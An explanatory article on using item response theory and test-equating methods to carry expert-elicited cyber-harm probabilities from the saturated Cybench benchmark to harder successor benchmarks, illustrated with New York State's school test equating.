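# Linking harder AI benchmarks to saturated ones: test equating and the transfer of harm probabilities

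## Saturated benchmarks, harm probabilities and test scales

Test linking is a family of statistical methods for relating scores on one test to scores on another. Examination boards use it to compare pupils who sat different papers. AI evaluators have a similar need, because they compare AI models on benchmarks (standardized sets of tasks) and move to a harder benchmark when the current one no longer separates the strongest models, which can happen within a year.

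Changing benchmarks creates a particular difficulty in risk modelling. Some researchers estimate the danger from an AI model using its benchmark results. They show experts a benchmark task and ask how likely a certain harm would be if attackers had an AI model that could solve this task but little beyond it. The experts' answers for tasks of rising difficulty form a table that matches levels on the benchmark to estimated probabilities of harm. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) presents such a table for malware creation, based on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises. An evaluator can then run the benchmark on a new AI model and look up the probability.

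This works only while AI models differ in where they fall on the table. In December 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) still counted Cybench as unsaturated, because Claude 4.5 solved about 60% of its tasks, and used it in nine models of cyberattack. Four months later, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview had solved all the tasks in a 35-task subset of Cybench, on all ten attempts at each. The company concluded that the benchmark was no longer informative enough about the strongest models.

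A benchmark in this state is saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines saturation as the state in which the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores approach the highest level observed on the benchmark. The paper uses "stagnation" for a tie among top models at any score. The difference matters for a harm table because if the five best models all score 60%, a better one can still appear and move to a higher row, but at the ceiling there is no higher row.

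Successor benchmarks are arriving quickly. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes one that Irregular, a testing laboratory that works with OpenAI and Anthropic, released in late June 2026, and similar efforts by the companies Wiz and Vals AI. A score on a new benchmark has no harm probability attached until experts supply one. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which sets out the procedure behind the nine cyberattack models, a single risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people with a rare combination of expertise. Such a model often contains tens of quantities, and the experts estimate most of them at about five levels of capability. Axios reports that Stanford's 2026 AI Index warned that evaluations meant to stay hard for years now saturate in months. A team that started from scratch for each benchmark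 could therefore finish its estimates shortly before that benchmark saturated.

Language models can simulate the experts at far lower cost, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues tried this too. The simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human panel, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often much lower. This difference is a reason to ask whether the human answers already collected can be used for the new benchmark.

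### Two links between a new score and a harm

To reuse the old harm probabilities, an evaluator needs one link from scores on the new benchmark to scores on the old one, and another from capability to harm.

Evaluators can estimate the link between the benchmarks statistically by running the same AI models on both and comparing the results. If their estimate is wrong, they can find the error by collecting more data.

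The link from capability to harm rests on expert judgement, and benchmark results cannot confirm or refute it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* asks experts to suppose that an AI model solves the named task more than nine times in ten, solves easier tasks as well, and mostly fails at harder ones. It also encourages them to infer what else such a model could do and to consider which defences would still work against it. Each probability therefore applies to an imagined model with the range of skills the experts thought typical of that level, used against the defences they had in mind. If the experts estimated 50% when the true probability was 20%, even a perfect link between the benchmarks would preserve that error.

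The same paper includes a check that bears on both links together. Experts simulated by language models estimated the added risk from AI models' known results on Cybench and on BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. For the same AI model, the two estimates were within 3.6 percentage points of each other. This is mildly encouraging because it suggests that different cyber benchmarks can lead to similar probabilities. But both estimates came from the same source, so they could agree and still be wrong.

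### Item response theory

A percentage score depends on the tasks in the test as much as on the test-taker, so scoring 60% on a hard benchmark takes more ability than scoring 60% on an easy one. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that separates these two influences. The models use a table with a row for each test-taker and a column for each item (a question or task). The Stanford AIMS Lab publishes such a table for Cybench, covering 8 AI models and 40 tasks. Each cell gives the share of a task's subtasks that the AI model solved, though the simplest IRT formulas need only success or failure.

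From this table a program estimates an ability for each test-taker, written θ, and a difficulty for each item, written b. The one-parameter formula, also known as the Rasch model after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, connects them:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

The chance of success depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. It is 50% when the two are equal, 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, 88% at two units above and 95% at three. When ability is one unit below difficulty, the chance is 27%.

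The unit is the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds of success. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 75% chance of success gives odds of 3 to 1, or about 1.10 logits. In the one-parameter formula, the logarithm of the odds equals θ − b.

Truong and Koyejo (2025) show in *AI Measurement Science* that, under this formula, dividing one AI model's odds of success on an item by another's cancels the item's difficulty. This makes the formula attractive for linking. An AI model one logit above another has about 2.7 times its odds of success on every item. If the formula holds across a hard benchmark and an easy one, both measure the same gap between any two AI models.

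Real items are less uniform. Some separate strong from weak test-takers sharply, and others hardly do. The two-parameter formula adds a discrimination, a, which multiplies the difference θ − b. At one unit above the difficulty, an item with a = 2 gives an 88% chance of success and an item with a = 0.5 gives 62%. In multiple-choice tests even a very weak test-taker sometimes guesses right, and the three-parameter formula allows for that with a lower limit, c:

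P(success) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

For a multiple-choice question with four options, the guessing parameter c is about 0.25, so a test-taker whose ability equals the question's difficulty succeeds 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% if guessing were impossible. For a hacking exercise that requires a secret string of characters, c is practically zero.

The choice of formula affects what a score means, because each formula defines ability differently. Truong and Koyejo prove that under the one-parameter formula, the number of correct answers holds all the information about ability, so it doesn't matter which items were answered correctly. Jo and Wilson (2026) point out in *Position* that when items vary in discrimination, two AI models with the same accuracy can receive different abilities because their errors fall on different items.

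Jo and Wilson also doubt that AI models behave as the theory requires. IRT treats surprising failures as chance events that are independent across items. But an AI model's failures often depend on the phrasing of the task or the settings of the run, which can shift many results in the same direction. This does not rule out IRT for benchmarks, but the error margins from a standard IRT program are probably too narrow.

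### An arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit

Adding 5 to every ability θ and every difficulty b leaves each difference θ − b unchanged, and with it every predicted chance of success. The results therefore cannot determine where zero belongs. Programs set it by convention, commonly by making the difficulties sum to zero or by setting the test-takers' average ability to zero.

The unit is arbitrary in the same way. With discriminations in the formula, an analyst can double every ability and difficulty, halve every discrimination, and again leave the predictions unchanged. The one-parameter formula fixes the unit within each benchmark by setting all discriminations to 1, but two benchmarks fitted separately can still have different units. If the items on one discriminate half as sharply as those on the other, two AI models that are one logit apart on the sharper benchmark's scale will be half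 a logit apart on the other's.

An ability of 0 on an old benchmark is therefore not the same as an ability of 0 on its successor, just as 0°C is not the same temperature as 0°F, so comparing abilities across the two benchmarks requires a conversion between their scales.

### What a ceiling does to the estimate

Take a test of 40 equally difficult tasks and set their difficulty at zero. The best estimate of ability is the value at which the formula predicts the share of successes that the evaluator observed. For k correct answers this is

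θ = ln(k / (40 − k))

| Correct answers out of 40 | Estimated ability (logits) | Standard error (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.32 |
| 21 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 30 | 1.10 | 0.37 |
| 38 | 2.94 | 0.73 |
| 39 | 3.66 | 1.01 |
| 40 | no finite value | – |

In the middle of the range, going from 20 to 21 correct answers raises the estimate by 0.10 logits. Near the top, going from 38 to 39 raises it by 0.72, about seven times as much, and the margin of error is more than twice as large. With all 40 correct, the formula divides by zero and there is no finite estimate, because a higher ability always fits a perfect score slightly better.

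A perfect score still gives a lower bound on ability, but not a useful estimate of how far above that bound the ability lies. An AI model with an ability of 2.55 would get all 40 tasks right only about one time in twenty, so the true ability of a model with a perfect score is probably higher. The chance of a perfect score is 76% at an ability of 5 and 99% at 8. The difference between 5 and 8 is as large as the difference in ability between a model that solves half the tasks and one that solves 95% of them, but models at 5 and 8 would both most likely score 40 on this test.

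Repeating a saturated test does little to narrow the estimate of an AI model's ability. All 350 of Anthropic's attempts (ten at each of 35 tasks) succeeded, which raises the lower bound on the model's ability but sets no upper bound. Some programs report a finite ability for a perfect score because they assume in advance how abilities are distributed. The estimate's distance above the test's ceiling then comes from that assumption, not from the test. To measure such a model's ability, the evaluator needs harder tasks and a way to express the results on the old scale.

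### Two ways to join tests

Two tests with nothing in common cannot share a scale. Psychometricians, the statisticians of testing, supply the overlap in one of two ways:

```
Shared items
  group A  -->  old items + anchor items
  group B  -->  anchor items + new items

Shared test-takers
  same group  -->  old items
  same group  -->  new items
```

In the shared-item design, different groups take the two tests, but some items, called anchor items, appear in both. Suppose the anchor items are among the harder ones on the old test, with an average difficulty of 1.5 logits, and among the easier ones on the new test, with an average of −1.5. Because the items are the same, the analyst adds 3 logits to every value on the new scale to place it on the old one.

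In the design with shared test-takers, the tests need no items in common. For example, an old and a new benchmark might have 40 tasks each, with equal difficulties within each benchmark. An AI model solves 35 of the old tasks and 10 of the new ones, which puts it at 1.95 on the old scale and −1.10 on the new, so the scales are 3.04 logits apart. A weaker AI model solves 30 and 5. The gap is again 3.04, which suggests that the scales also have the same unit. A stronger AI model solves all 40 old tasks and 30 of the new ones. Its perfect score on the old benchmark yields no finite ability estimate, but its score on the new one puts it at 1.10, which is 4.14 on the old scale. An AI model at that level has roughly an even chance of solving all 40 old tasks, so the estimate is consistent with the perfect score.

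School examiners rely on shared items to link tests, since few pupils can sit two full tests and practice on one affects scores on the other. AI evaluators can run one model on as many benchmarks as they can pay for, and separately built benchmarks rarely have tasks in common. Common-model linking, which connects benchmarks through models run on both, is therefore the natural design for AI evaluation, and composite scales such as the Epoch Capabilities Index use it. The models must be of the right strength. A model that solves every old task, or none of the new ones, has no finite ability estimate on one of the two scales and cannot help determine the distance between them. The harder the new benchmark, the fewer models fall in the usable range on both.

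Equating is the strictest kind of linking. It lets an examiner use matching scores on two tests interchangeably, as with two forms of the same school examination. Weaker kinds of linking establish only which scores correspond for a given group of test-takers, and the correspondence may change with the group.

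## Cybench and the probability of successful malware

The malware table comes from a pilot study that Murray and colleagues ran in 2025. A link from Cybench to a newer benchmark would have to transfer this table.

### One step of one attack

The experts considered a cybercrime group that attacks a large American company in the S&P 500 index. The group sends phishing emails tailored to their recipients, gets into the company's systems and installs malware. It then moves through the network, gains administrator rights, and either steals data or money or demands a ransom. Murray and colleagues divided this scenario into six components: the number of groups that would try such an attack, the number of attempts each would make per year, the probabilities of success for the phishing, the malware and the final objectives, and the damage from each successful attack.

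The pilot covers only the malware step. The researchers chose it because writing malware is close to ordinary coding, for which several benchmarks exist. The estimates assume that the phishing has already worked and that the group has full use of the AI model, either by getting around the safeguards or by holding a copy of the model. They are therefore not probabilities of a successful attack, which also depends on the other steps.

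The group was assumed to succeed at this step 25% of the time without AI, a baseline taken from professional forecasters in a separate study. For each of five Cybench tasks, the experts then estimated how likely the group would be to create the malware with help from an AI model that can solve that task but none harder.

### Tasks, experts and discussion

Cybench consists of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a program or decodes a file to find a hidden string. Each task has a first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took. These times range from a few minutes to more than 24 hours and rank the tasks by difficulty, a ranking that most benchmarks lack. Tasks that took humans longer also tend to be harder for AI models. In the original Cybench tests of eight models, no model working without guidance solved a task that had taken the fastest human team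 more than 11 minutes.

The measure has weaknesses, some of which the experts pointed out. A task can take a long time because it is tedious or depends on a small piece of specialist knowledge. The fastest team's time may also be a poor guide to what an average team would find hard.

Murray and colleagues picked five offensive tasks that were related to malware and spread across the range of solve times. They invited twenty experts, of whom eleven accepted and nine attended. Two left after the first hour. The researchers discarded the answers of two others, who had misread the question. This left seven experts for the two easiest tasks and five for the other three.

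The workshop took two hours and followed the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"), a variant of the Delphi method. In this protocol, experts estimate separately, compare their answers and then revise them. They use the discussion to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, and need not agree at the end. The workshop's experts worked in two groups and spent 15 minutes on each task. They had seven and a half minutes to read a description and make a first estimate, five to discuss, and two and a half to revise. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drafted the descriptions, and one of Cybench's creators reviewed them.

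### The estimates

Murray and colleagues published every expert's answers. The averages below come from the revised estimates.

| Hardest task the AI model can solve | Fastest human solve | Group A | Group B | All experts | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 min | 28% | 27% | 28% | 25.5–30% |
| Network Tools | 42 min | 42% | 28% | 36% | 27–45% |
| Unbreakable | 123 min | 39% | 30% | 35% | 30–45% |
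| Just Another Pickle Jail | 244 min | 58% | 33% | 48% | 33–60% |
| Frog WAF | 330 min | 72% | 38% | 58% | 38–75% |

To estimate the probabilities between these five points, the researchers fitted a curve by Bayesian interpolation, which gives less weight to points where the experts disagree. They offered the curve as an illustration of the trend and warned against reading precise values from it. They then marked the curve with the longest solve time that each of three models of the period (o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o) could handle consistently. They concluded that such models raise the probability of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that models which saturate Cybench would raise it to 40–65%.

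Even the wider of these ranges understates the disagreement. For Frog WAF, the three remaining experts in group A answered 70%, 70% and 75%, while the two in group B both answered 38%. The average, 58%, falls between the two groups' estimates.

The groups had reached different views of what the exercises prove. Group A reasoned that many criminal groups have limited skills, so a model able to solve hard technical problems would help them a great deal. Group B reasoned that an exercise isolates one problem while real malware development involves many connected ones, and that using an AI model well is itself a rare skill. Discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together. One member of group B lowered their estimate for the easiest task from 75% to 30%. The five answers for Frog WAF are thus closer to two independent opinions than to five.

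More benchmark results would not settle this dispute. Murray and colleagues themselves concluded that more capture-the-flag exercises would not help. They recommended tests closer to the real harm, such as uplift studies, which compare how well people perform with and without AI.

The wording of the question also caused problems. Experts asked what defences the company had, how much time the attackers had, and whether "can solve" meant once or consistently. The last ambiguity is a serious problem for placing the answers on an ability scale, because under the one-parameter formula, a model that solves a task one time in ten is 4.4 logits below one that solves it nine times in ten. Some participants also felt inclined to raise their estimate at each step because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

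### What the experts judged, and where the table ends

The experts judged particular tasks and never saw a benchmark score or an ability estimate. This shows in the row for Unbreakable, a task about bypassing restrictions on Python code. It took the fastest humans almost three times as long as Network Tools, yet two experts in group A lowered their estimates. One of them, who went from 45% to 40%, said the task was more tedious and needed less creativity. The same expert gave a higher figure for Frog WAF, partly because companies commonly use the kind of firewall it involves.

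Two tasks of equal difficulty could therefore have received different probabilities. An ability scale places both tasks at the same point, so it cannot preserve that difference.

Four of the 40 tasks in Cybench are harder than Frog WAF, which also matters for a transfer. Their solve times are longer, with three in the five-hour range and one at 24 hours. Murray and colleagues left them out because they had less to do with malware. A model that solved every task up to and including Frog WAF, and none of the harder ones, would score 36 out of 40, or 90%. The experts gave no estimate for a model that could also solve the remaining four.

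The table is also uneven below that point. A later list ranks by solve time the 42 tasks in Cybench's code repository, two more than in the original paper. The pilot's five tasks are at positions 7, 17, 31, 36 and 37. The average estimate hardly changes between positions 17 and 31, then rises by 23 percentage points between positions 31 and 37. Pickle Jail and Frog WAF are next to each other on the list, but their averages differ by ten points. If a model solves tasks in this order, most of the increase in estimated risk falls between scores of about 74% and 88%. A small error in placing a model within that range would change its probability considerably.

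### From one step to nine attack models

SaferAI, the organization behind the pilot, generalized the approach in December 2025 in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. The researchers choose attack scenarios, break each into parameters and estimate every parameter for a world without AI. They then assign a benchmark to each parameter, ask experts for the parameter's value at about five levels of capability, and combine the answers into a distribution of total harm. This produces a column of estimates for each parameter, including quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, instead of the pilot's single column of probabilities.

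Some changes address the pilot's problems. "Can solve" now means solving a task more than nine times in ten. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between them. Experienced forecasters question the experts' reasoning. A computer simulation then combines the parameters, taking all the values in each run from the same expert to avoid mixing incompatible views of the attack. SaferAI also falsified three of the twelve baseline probabilities it sent to a reviewer to test whether he would notice, and he objected to all three.

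The stricter definition has a drawback, because the imagined model must also mostly fail on anything harder than the named task. Under the one-parameter formula, the success rate falls from 90% to 50% only if the next task is 2.2 logits harder. Forty tasks spaced that far apart would span 86 logits, which is implausible, so a real model's success rate will decline more gradually than the experts were told to assume.

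SaferAI requires a benchmark to be unsaturated when it is added to a risk model. It also looks for acceptance among researchers, relevance to the attack, a fixed scoring rule, realistic tasks and a ranking by difficulty. Each parameter depends on only one benchmark, because with two the experts would have to estimate a value for every combination of levels. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* suggests solving this in future work with a latent variable, a single unobserved capability that several benchmarks measure together. The ability θ in item response theory is one such variable.

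For the nine cyberattack models that apply the procedure, Murray and colleagues considered 24 benchmarks and kept two. They generally used Cybench for parameters that involve cryptography or inventive use of tools, and BountyBench for those that involve exploiting vulnerabilities in working systems. The models cover scenarios ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by a state. Nine human experts made estimates for only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. It has ten parameters with five tasks each, so every expert had to supply 50 sets of estimates. Simulated experts made the estimates for the other eight scenarios.

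In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI models of autumn 2025 raised the expected damage above the baseline, and models that saturated both benchmarks raised it further. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They also found that the human experts' estimates rose more steeply across the BountyBench tasks than across the Cybench tasks. They could not tell whether this was because BountyBench is more relevant to the parameters it informs or because its five tasks cover a wider range of difficulty.

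The highest Cybench level in these models is the task Randsubware, which ranks 38th of 42. This table, like the pilot's, therefore stops at about 90% of the benchmark.

### From a score to a row

Developers often publish an overall score without listing the tasks their model solved, so an evaluator must estimate the hardest solved task from the score before using the table. Murray and colleagues did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic reported a score of 55% on 37 tasks, or about 20 solved. They counted the five tasks Anthropic had not run as failures, which gives 20 out of 42, and assumed that the model had solved the 20 tasks with the shortest human solve times. The hardest of these took the fastest humans 45 minutes.

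Neither panel had judged that exact task. The simulated experts had judged one with a solve time of 43 minutes, but the nearest easier task on the human experts' list took only 11 minutes. The same AI model therefore falls at noticeably different levels in the two tables.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's actual results did not follow the assumed order either. It solved 99% of the tasks with solve times under 21 minutes, 50% of those between 21 and 90 minutes, and 14% of the longer ones, so it failed many tasks of medium difficulty while solving some hard ones.

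BountyBench has no solve times, so Murray and colleagues used a cruder rule. An AI system built on OpenAI's o3 had solved five tasks, at positions 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 in a difficulty ranking that SaferAI produced with the help of language models. These positions add up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105 and those from 1 to 15 add up to 120, so they treated the system as able to solve the first 14 tasks. Unlike this rule, an ability estimate from item response theory would also take account of the tasks the system failed.

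### When Cybench saturated

At the end of 2025, AI models' scores on Cybench still differed widely. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published scores for seven models that December. OpenAI's GPT-5 led with 73.5%, followed by gpt-oss, also from OpenAI, at 49.5% and Anthropic's Opus 4 at 46.9%. Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, scored 40.0%, and DeepSeek's R1 came last with 16.7%. GPT-5 was already four months old, so a newer model may have scored higher.

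In the simplest conversion, GPT-5's score of 73.5% corresponds to solving the first 30 of the 42 tasks. Unbreakable is the 31st, so GPT-5 would fall in the pilot's second row, where the experts' average is 36%.

Claude Mythos Preview's perfect results show that Cybench was saturated by April 2026. They are not strictly comparable with CAISI's scores, because Anthropic used its own set-up and left out at least five of the tasks, so they don't prove that the model can solve the whole benchmark. The last row of the pilot's table is the highest level, so the model could not be placed above it. The experts' answers for that row ranged from 38% to 75%.

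## Two forms of a school test joined by shared questions

Every year, New York State tests pupils in grades 3 to 8 in English and mathematics with largely new questions. In the summer of 2023, the state set the scores that count as proficient. Each later test needs a conversion so that the same standard can be applied to different questions. An evaluator would need a similar conversion to apply old harm probabilities to a new benchmark.

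The New York State Education Department's *New York State Testing Program 2024* (2024) describes how the testing company NWEA made the conversion for 2024. The main example here is the Grade 5 mathematics test. It had 37 questions worth 44 points, and NWEA analysed the answers of 152,137 pupils.

### A harder test or a weaker group

Suppose pupils average 60% on one year's test and a different group averages 50% on the next year's. These averages alone don't show whether the questions were harder or the pupils were weaker.

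Anchor items, the questions common to both tests, can show whether the second group scored lower because it is weaker or because its test is harder. If both groups score 60% on the anchors, they are about equally able, and the second test must be harder. If they score 60% and 50% on the anchors, as they did on the full tests, the second group is weaker, and the tests are about equally hard. If the second group scores 55% on the anchors, that would suggest both that it is somewhat weaker and that its test is somewhat harder.

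Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, calls this the "nonequivalent groups with anchor test" design and traces it to the SAT, the American college admission test, which used anchors in 1941. Nobody observes how either group would have done on the other group's test, so the analyst has to assume that this can be inferred from the anchors. The anchors therefore need to be representative of both tests. If they covered only fractions, a group that had learned fractions well would look stronger in all of mathematics.

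Outsiders cannot easily judge a change in results without the details of the link. In August 2026, the advocacy group EdTrust-New York (2026) called for an independent audit of the state's English tests. The share of proficient pupils had risen by seven percentage points in one year and dropped significantly the next, and the group doubted that the earlier gain was real. Readers cannot tell from the percentages alone whether the pupils, the questions or the link changed.

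### New York's procedure

New York releases questions after each test, so it cannot rely on last year's scored questions as anchors. It also places trial questions in its tests, and some of these return in later years as scored questions. The 2024 anchors were multiple-choice questions that earlier pupils had answered as trial questions. They made up 59–75% of the questions on each test and 48–63% of the points. The tests also include questions with written answers, but none of these were anchors. The link therefore assumes that pupils' progress on multiple-choice questions is a good guide to their progress on the rest.

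NWEA first fitted the two-parameter formula to the 2024 answers alone, using an extended version for questions that allow partial credit. This step, called calibration, gave each question a difficulty and a discrimination on a scale specific to 2024.

It then compared the anchors' new values with the values stored from earlier years, and looked for the multiplier and the shift that brought them closest together. For Grade 5 mathematics the result was

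base-scale value = 0.990 × 2024 value + 0.028

A question with a difficulty of 1.00 on the 2024 scale therefore has a difficulty of 1.02 on the base scale from 2023. The correction is larger in Grade 4, where the same value becomes 1.23.

If the calibration set each group's average ability at zero, as is common, a positive shift also means that the 2024 pupils were stronger than the group that defined the base scale. The shift was positive in five of the six mathematics grades and negative in all six English grades.

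To build the conversion table, NWEA calculated how many points a pupil of each ability would be expected to earn. A pupil with 21 points receives the ability at which the expected total is 21. A fixed formula, 27.23 × ability + 451.24, converts this ability into the scale score that families see. If no scale score falls exactly on a threshold, NWEA raises the nearest score below the threshold to meet it.

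| Points out of 44 | Scale score | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 432 | Lowest score in Level 2 |
| 21 | 450 | Lowest score in Level 3 (proficient) |
| 33 | 483 | Lowest score in Level 4 |
| 43 | 518 | Level 4 |
| 44 | 521 | Level 4 |

Two pupils with the same number of points get the same scale score, whichever questions they answered correctly. New York ignores the pattern of answers to keep the scoring simple.

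Even a small error in the link would affect many pupils. In Grade 5 mathematics, 4,958 pupils scored exactly 21 points. A link that placed everyone three scale points (about 0.11 units of ability) too low would raise the proficiency threshold to 22 points, and those pupils would no longer count as proficient.

The formula gives no usable estimates at the top of the table, so NWEA by convention sets the highest abilities in equal steps of 0.12 units, which produces the three-point difference between 518 and 521. This choice hardly matters in New York, where only 311 of about 156,000 pupils had a perfect score.

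### The mean-sigma method and a leaked anchor

NWEA used a computer search to find the multiplier and the shift. The mean-sigma method can be done by hand and uses only the anchors' difficulties. It gives these difficulties the same mean and standard deviation (sigma, the usual measure of spread) on both scales.

Suppose three anchor questions have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 on the old scale and −1.8, −0.6 and 0.6 on the new one. The means are 0 on the old scale and −0.6 on the new, and the standard deviations are 0.816 and 0.980.

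multiplier = 0.816 / 0.980 = 0.833

shift = 0 − 0.833 × (−0.6) = 0.5

old value = 0.833 × new value + 0.5

This brings all three anchors exactly to their old positions. A new item with a difficulty of 2.4 moves to 0.833 × 2.4 + 0.5 = 2.5. It is much harder than any of the anchors, so its position depends on the line staying straight beyond them.

If the hardest anchor leaks before the new group takes the test, more of its members answer it correctly, and the anchor's estimated difficulty on the new scale falls from 0.6 to −0.6. The anchors' mean on that scale drops to −1.0 and their standard deviation to 0.566. The multiplier and the shift both become 1.443, and the new item's estimated difficulty becomes 4.9 instead of 2.5.

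The error has two parts. The leak makes the new group look more able than it is, because the group did well on an item that used to be hard. This raises the shift, which moves all the new group's abilities and all the new items upwards. The leak also brings the anchors closer together on the new scale. The method therefore stretches that scale, which most affects items and test-takers far above the anchors.

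The stretching depends on which anchor leaks. The table shows how the same new item is affected when one anchor becomes 1.2 logits easier. The last column gives the results for a simpler link, which only adds the difference between the means and leaves the unit unchanged.

| Leaked anchor | Mean-sigma link | New item, mean-sigma | New item, shift only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.833 × new + 0.50 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
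| Hardest | 1.443 × new + 1.44 | 4.9 | 3.4 |
| Middle | 0.722 × new + 0.72 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Easiest | 0.546 × new + 0.55 | 1.9 | 3.4 |

With the shift-only link, a leak adds 0.4 logits whichever anchor it affects, because the 1.2 logits are divided among three anchors. With mean-sigma, the error ranges from +2.4 to −0.6 logits, depending on which anchor leaks. A leak of the easiest anchor spreads the anchors out, so the method compresses the new scale and places the hard item too low.

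The shift-only link wrongly puts the item at 3.0 even without a leak, because it cannot correct for the difference in units between the two scales. It is the better choice only when there is good reason to think the units are the same.

For a harm table, the direction of the error matters as much as its size. If the leak has stretched the new scale, a strong AI model's converted score on the old scale is too high, and the evaluator overestimates the probability of harm. If the leak has compressed the new scale, the converted score of a model far above the anchors is too low, and the evaluator underestimates that probability.

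More anchors reduce the effect of a leak. Judging from the range New York reports, the Grade 5 mathematics test had between 22 and 28 anchors. With that many, the same leak would move a shift-only link by about 0.05 logits.

### Characteristic curves and other calibration methods

The mean-sigma method treats every difficulty as equally well known, although some are very uncertain. The hardest question on the Grade 5 mathematics test had a difficulty of 2.73 and a low discrimination of 0.47. If its difficulty were half a unit higher, an average pupil's chance of success would fall only from 10% to 7%. It is therefore hard to estimate the difficulty precisely from pupils' answers, but a change of that size could noticeably alter a mean-sigma link.

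Characteristic-curve methods avoid this by comparing chances of success instead of difficulties. An item's characteristic curve shows the chance of success at each level of ability. NWEA used the Stocking-Lord method, which adds up the curves of all the anchors and chooses the multiplier and shift that bring the old and new totals closest together. The method uses discriminations as well as difficulties, and poorly measured items have less influence. But errors can cancel in the total when one anchor has become easier and another harder. The related Haebara method prevents this by comparing the curves item by item.

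These methods all begin with separate calibration, in which the analyst fits each test on its own and then aligns the results. The tutorial *IRT Equating using mirt* describes two alternatives.

In concurrent calibration, also called joint calibration, the analyst fits both tests at once and treats the questions that a group did not see as missing data. This puts all the questions on the same scale from the start and makes full use of the data. But each anchor gets a single difficulty estimate, so the analyst will miss any change in its difficulty between the groups unless they check for it separately. Adding new results can also change the estimates for old questions, which is awkward if thresholds or harm probabilities are already attached to those estimates.

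In fixed-parameter calibration, also called anchored calibration, the analyst keeps the anchors at their old values and estimates only the new questions, so the old scale does not change. But the method treats the old values as error-free, and if an anchor has changed, the resulting error carries into the new ability and difficulty estimates.

Separate calibration produces two estimates for each anchor, which makes changes easier to see. But it needs an extra alignment step, which adds some error.

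### Items that work differently for different groups

A question can be harder for members of one group than for equally able members of another. For example, a mathematics problem about baseball may be harder for pupils who do not know the rules. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning. A lower success rate in one group does not by itself show it, because that group may be weaker at mathematics.

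The comparison must therefore be between people of similar ability. The Mantel-Haenszel method, which New York uses for questions marked right or wrong, sorts test-takers into bands by total score and compares the groups within each band. Here is an invented example with two bands:

| Total score | Group 1 correct | Group 2 correct | Group 1's odds ÷ group 2's odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 25% | 2 |
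| High | 80% | 67% | 2 |

If an item worked the same way in both groups, the ratio would be close to 1 in each band. Here, group 1's odds of success are twice group 2's, although their total scores are similar. The natural logarithm of 2 is 0.69, so the item is about 0.7 logits harder for group 2. The method combines the bands into a single ratio and tests whether it differs from 1 by more than chance would explain.

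A combined ratio can miss a question that favours one group among weak test-takers and the other among strong ones. Analysts can find such questions by comparing the groups' full characteristic curves. Even a clear statistical difference does not prove that a question is unfair, so New York has content specialists review flagged questions.

Anchor drift is the same problem with two years in place of two groups. An anchor drifts if it becomes easier or harder relative to the others, perhaps because it leaked or because schools began to teach its topic differently. NWEA checked each anchor after alignment by comparing its old and new characteristic curves:

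d² = sum of [new chance of success − old chance of success]² × weight

The sum runs over a range of abilities, each with a weight. If the weights add up to 1, a gap of ten percentage points at every ability gives d² = 0.01. If any anchor exceeded that value, NWEA flagged the one with the largest d² and considered removing it. Before deciding, NWEA looked at other statistics and checked how the link changed without that anchor. It could then repeat the process with the remaining anchors. For 2024, NWEA removed one anchor from each mathematics test and none from the English tests, with the Education Department's approval.

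Deciding whether to remove an anchor that has become easier takes judgement as well as calculation, because the statistics look alike whether schools taught its topic better or pupils had seen it before. Removing the anchor may hide real progress if teaching improved, and keeping it exaggerates progress if pupils had already seen it.

With few anchors, the check can also flag the wrong item. If the hardest of the three anchors above leaks, the mean-sigma link puts the anchors at −1.15, 0.58 and 0.58 instead of −1, 0 and 1. The middle anchor is then furthest from its old position, although it has not changed. Removing it would move the new item from 4.9 to 6.0, while removing the leaked anchor would restore the correct value of 2.5. A single leaked anchor stands out much more clearly among two dozen.

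Comparing the anchors with one another cannot reveal a change that affects them all equally. If every anchor became half a logit easier, their relative difficulties would stay the same, and the new group would appear half a logit more able. The same would happen if an AI model had trained on all the anchor questions. Detecting the error would require outside evidence, such as results on questions that could not have leaked.

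### The conditions for equating

A good set of anchors is not enough to make the scores on two tests interchangeable. Psychometricians usually list five conditions for equating:

| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Same construct | Both tests measure the same knowledge or skill |
| Equal reliability | Both measure it with the same precision |
| Symmetry | Converting a score to the other test and back returns the original score |
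| Equity | Test-takers have no reason to prefer one test to the other |
| Population invariance | The link is the same in every subgroup |

According to *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, four of these match the conditions that other writers credit to Frederic Lord's 1980 work. Equal reliability comes from a later list by the psychometricians Neil Dorans and Paul Holland, and the article treats it as more of a convenience than a requirement. Moses adds that the two tests should be given under the same conditions and that their reliability should be high as well as equal. He also calls the equating conditions ideals that real tests are unlikely to meet perfectly.

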